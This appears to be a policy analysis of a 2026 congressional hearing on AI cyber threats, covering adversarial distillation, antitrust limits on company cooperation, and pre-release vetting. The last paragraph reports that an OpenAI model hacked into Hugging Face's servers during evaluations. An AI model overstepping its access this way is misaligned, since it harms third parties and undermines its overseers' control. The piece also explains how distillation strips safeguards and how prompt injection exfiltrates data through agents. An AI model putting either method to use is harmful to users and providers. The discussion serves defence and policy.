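CyberGym shows how quickly a hard test can become too easy. Wang and colleagues released it in June 2025, and even in a later version of their paper, which included GPT-5, the best systems solved only about a fifth of the tasks. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered it essentially saturated. Several of the same researchers have since built a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which uses 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. It tests the process from start to finish, requiring an agent to discover a flaw, demonstrate it and write a patch. That fills a gap, because Epoch AI knew of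 no public, unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It does not cover everything Meserole wanted, such as keeping access to a network. The AI Security Institute plans to add simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, because undefended networks will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

AI may not yet be much help in designing such tests. METR asked models to propose new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). CyberGym lasted about a year, and for now human experts have to write the harder tests.

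## Congress, June 2026: copied models, shared warnings and antitrust law

In written testimony to the House subcommittee, Meserole said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used AI agents for many stages of a cyberattack, from scouting a network to stealing its data. In autumn 2025 one attacker developed malware that used general-purpose models to generate malicious code while it ran. Less skilled criminals were also profiting, partly by selling ransomware that AI had written.

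He was especially concerned about small operators in water, energy, health care and local government. Many have weak defences and outdated systems, but attacking a small utility was often not worth a skilled attacker's limited time. It may become worthwhile if AI does most of the work.

Meserole presented this as a forecast and acknowledged in a footnote that nobody yet knows which attackers will gain most from AI. In Hendrix's transcript, Jack Cable points out that foreign adversaries broke into critical infrastructure in campaigns such as China's Volt Typhoon before they had AI. States already thought some of these targets worth attacking, so the change Meserole expects would probably come mainly from criminals, who have to cover their costs.

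### Copies without safeguards

Meserole said that adversarial distillation made all these threats worse. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* calls the practice adversarial when malicious actors copy someone else's model, often covertly and against the developer's terms. The student's capability depends partly on how many outputs these actors collect and how much computing power they have for training.

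A copied model lacks many of the original's safeguards because they are not part of the model itself. A provider runs filters and monitors around its model to block misuse, and the copier gets only the model's answers. The original's training to refuse dangerous requests does not reliably carry over either. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) explains that if the copy is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, users can easily remove any remaining refusals.

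Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with its Claude model, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*. That averages fewer than 700 messages per account, so no single account had to look unusual. Politicians often call adversarial distillation theft, but a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, questions that description. Meserole described the practice as a breach of the provider's terms of service.

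He warned that rival states can use distillation to speed up their AI development and then use the resulting abilities against the United States. He also warned that if they release the copies openly, attackers of every kind can use them without safeguards.

Meserole concluded that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without parallel action against distillation. This is too strong, since the criminals in Sandra Joyce's example managed without the newest models. She also described an underground market in jailbroken chatbots, some sold for as little as $99 a month, though not all were real. Attackers would keep the tools they already have even if distillation ended, and fixing a flaw in a water company's software protects it whichever model they use. Distillation has more effect on how soon attackers get the next generation of abilities.

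### The shrinking lead

Meserole said American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, but that the lead had fallen to "four to six months, something like that". He gave no source, and no date for the earlier figure. He said a robust ecosystem for distilling American models had emerged over the same period, and suggested the two were related.

The AI Security Institute has measured a similar gap, between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks. According to Just Security, it shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The later figure fits Meserole's estimate well, but the earlier one suggests a slower decline than he described. His starting point may be earlier than 2025, though, and comparing closed with open models is not quite the same as comparing American with foreign ones.

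There is good evidence that distillation helped Chinese developers. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) examined Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that distillation had become essential to the rise of the country's models. Developers especially wanted to copy step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to build. This makes Meserole's inference plausible, but it does not show how many of the eight to twelve lost months are due to copying.

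Chinese developers also do their own research and can learn from published work. More computing power would help them with both research and copying. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that distillation at scale still needs a lot of it. Seth Magaziner complained at the hearing that the administration was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China. Part of the change could also come from how Meserole measured the lead, because he counted from the release of American models. If American companies hold back finished models for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the measured gap shrinks even if Chinese developers are no faster.

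A better test would measure how quickly rivals catch up with a model they have had no chance to query. Fable, an Anthropic model more constrained than Mythos, may provide some evidence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Fable while developing its Kimi K3 model. If he is right, a rival copied Fable soon after gaining access to it. Distillation probably explains part of the shrinking lead, but nobody has shown how much.

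Cable worried more about dependence on Chinese models than about how their makers had built them. He said companies used these models because they performed best among the models a business can adapt for itself, and that the United States had no open-weight models at the frontier. He wanted the government to fund some, with safeguards included.

This could win customers back from Chinese developers, but would do little about Meserole's second concern. Attackers can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one, and a rival state that can download a model doesn't need to distill it.

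### What the companies tell one another

Meserole said the information needed to counter a distillation campaign was spread across many firms, which is a reason for them to share it.

The Forum's six members have had a voluntary information-sharing agreement since March 2025. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains, it covers three kinds of information:

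- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as the identities and methods of people trying to gain unauthorised access
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for instance to improve their tests or safeguards.

By February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It did not describe any of them or say how often members shared information, so outsiders cannot tell how useful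 the agreement has been.

The agreement's reach is also limited. The Forum planned a trial with other frontier companies, but in August SpaceXAI and smaller developers were still outside the Forum. Governments are not parties to the agreement either, although the Forum was exploring ways to include them. The agreement does not by itself keep policymakers informed, and for that Meserole pointed to the separate voluntary channels that many developers have with CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced models.

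The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, usually because the law requires it. If sharing a worrying discovery with a competitor triggered a duty to report it, companies would share less. This is a fair argument for having two systems, though it means regulators still need incident reporting.

News of the companies' April 2026 cooperation against distillation came from Bloomberg Government's unnamed sources, and Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) relayed the same report. But *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, treats the cooperation as something the companies had announced. Meserole's testimony in June is better evidence, and it suggests that the cooperation was quite limited.

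### Identifying distillation, but not countering it

Meserole said that Forum members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

The two conversations carry different legal risks. Companies might identify a campaign by comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use. FDD warns that even these comparisons could expose user data or information that bears on prices. Companies might have to act together to counter distillation, for example by all restricting a new type of model to trusted customers for a few months. If only one company did so, copiers could switch to a competitor's model. But an agreement to restrict supply is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and a court might treat it as illegal whatever its purpose.

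Even when courts weigh an agreement's benefits, they look mainly for benefits to competition. Just Security says public safety arguments tend to do badly. So the companies' caution is understandable, especially since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew, in late 2024, their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Antitrust law does not stop a company from acting alone, however. Joyce said that in January Google had disrupted a network of proxies that more than 500 threat actors were using, in some cases for distillation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Competitors may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. In a statement published with *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of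 Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that legal protection would mean companies "lose the excuse for staying silent".

Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on distillation in particular. He also wanted to know when information that companies give the government voluntarily might become public. Ogles, the chairman, invited the witnesses to send him proposals.

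### Six months without an answer

The guidance had not arrived by August, according to Just Security. In July, the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their general guidelines (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). In mid-November, several members of a panel of antitrust experts were still calling for guidance from the agencies when asked about safety cooperation (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

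The two agencies have issued such guidance before. In 2014 they said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies remained uneasy, and the following year Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. Guidance cannot stop private lawsuits, which are a real risk. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

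Seven weeks after the hearing, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would go well beyond guidance. It would give companies a defence in court if they could prove that they had cooperated in good faith and solely to address a listed AI security risk, such as distillation by China or loss of control over a model. The bill would also cover agreements to delay a model, if companies notified the Justice Department first. Google supports the bill, as does Just Security's article, whose authors had helped to develop the proposal.

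The provision on delays has become the most contentious part of the debate. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By the autumn, companies were asking for a much broader one that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

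These objections do not apply to what Meserole requested in June. The agencies could say whether competitors may compare suspicious accounts, and whether they may agree to block them, without letting anyone slow down development. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a special exemption, and several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months. But the hearing was six months ago, so a letter requested then might have arrived by now.

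Another bill, introduced in October, would have NIST develop guidance against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance could help companies recognise and resist an attack, but NIST does not enforce antitrust law and could not promise that joint action is legal.

### Help for defenders

Most of Meserole's other proposals build on existing programmes and security practices. He wanted defenders to get advanced AI before attackers do, through programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Defenders could use it to find and fix flaws, sort security alerts and rewrite old software in safer programming languages. He recommended familiar security measures such as access controls, penetration testing and constant monitoring. He also suggested that no single AI agent in a high-risk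 setting should have all three of these abilities: reading private data, taking in untrusted content and communicating with the outside world. An attacker who tricks an agent with all three can make it send the private data out.

These measures are sensible, but a rural hospital with few technical staff may struggle to use them. Joyce proposed grants to pay for expertise. Cable wanted software makers to remove whole classes of flaws before their products reach customers, which would leave the hospital with less to do.

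Meserole also advised strengthening existing information channels before creating new institutions, because trusted relationships take time to build. But CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025, according to Thompson (2026) in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*. The administration had proposed a new AI information-sharing centre in July 2025, but a CISA official said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for it.

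### Should vetting be mandatory?

Magaziner was glad that Anthropic had warned the government and other companies about Mythos before any wide release, but he did not want to rely on the next developer doing the same. Early government access under President Trump's new executive order was only voluntary. He thought this still meant "crossing our fingers" and asked the witnesses whether vetting should be mandatory.

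Only Cable answered. He preferred the voluntary approach because he thought wider access would help defenders more than attackers, and because open-weight models were only a couple of months behind anyway. In the next round, Magaziner asked which part of government should do the vetting. Meserole said it would be hard to assess models without relevant expertise, and praised the expertise CAISI had built. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but Magaziner understood that the order gave the main role to the Treasury. Meserole did not say which department he preferred.

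He also declined to say whether the United States needed an open-weight strategy, explaining that the Forum worked on the safety and security of models, not their development. This was less convincing, because whether and how to release powerful models openly is also a safety question. He had himself warned minutes earlier about what attackers could do with openly released copies.

The Forum's ban on lobbying explains why Meserole would not endorse or oppose a mandatory system. But the ban would have let him tell Congress how long a thorough test takes, or what testers are likely to miss in 30 days. Either answer would have helped members judge both kinds of vetting.

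The antitrust problem he described strengthens the case for a mandatory system. A company that gives the government extra time to test its model may lose ground to competitors, and an agreement among all of them to wait might be illegal. A legal requirement would impose the same delay on everyone without such an agreement, and it would also bind developers with no interest in cooperating.

A thirty-day delay could use up a sixth to a quarter of a four-to-six-month lead. But the loss would be smaller if distillation is a major reason the lead is shrinking, because rivals cannot start copying a model until they have access to it.

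Matthew Guariglia raised two objections that testing expertise would not settle. He warned that nothing in the order stopped the government from using early access to hoard software flaws for spying, and he feared that companies the administration favoured would get better defensive tools than others. A mandatory system would need rules for the government as well as for developers.

Within weeks of the hearing, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which lasted 18 days. Also after the hearing, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Although the framework is voluntary, a developer that has seen officials restrict a competitor's models has a strong reason to cooperate. It has less idea what would satisfy those officials, which clear binding rules could specify.

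Even mandatory vetting before release could come too late. During internal evaluations, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought in August to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill had not become law by early December.
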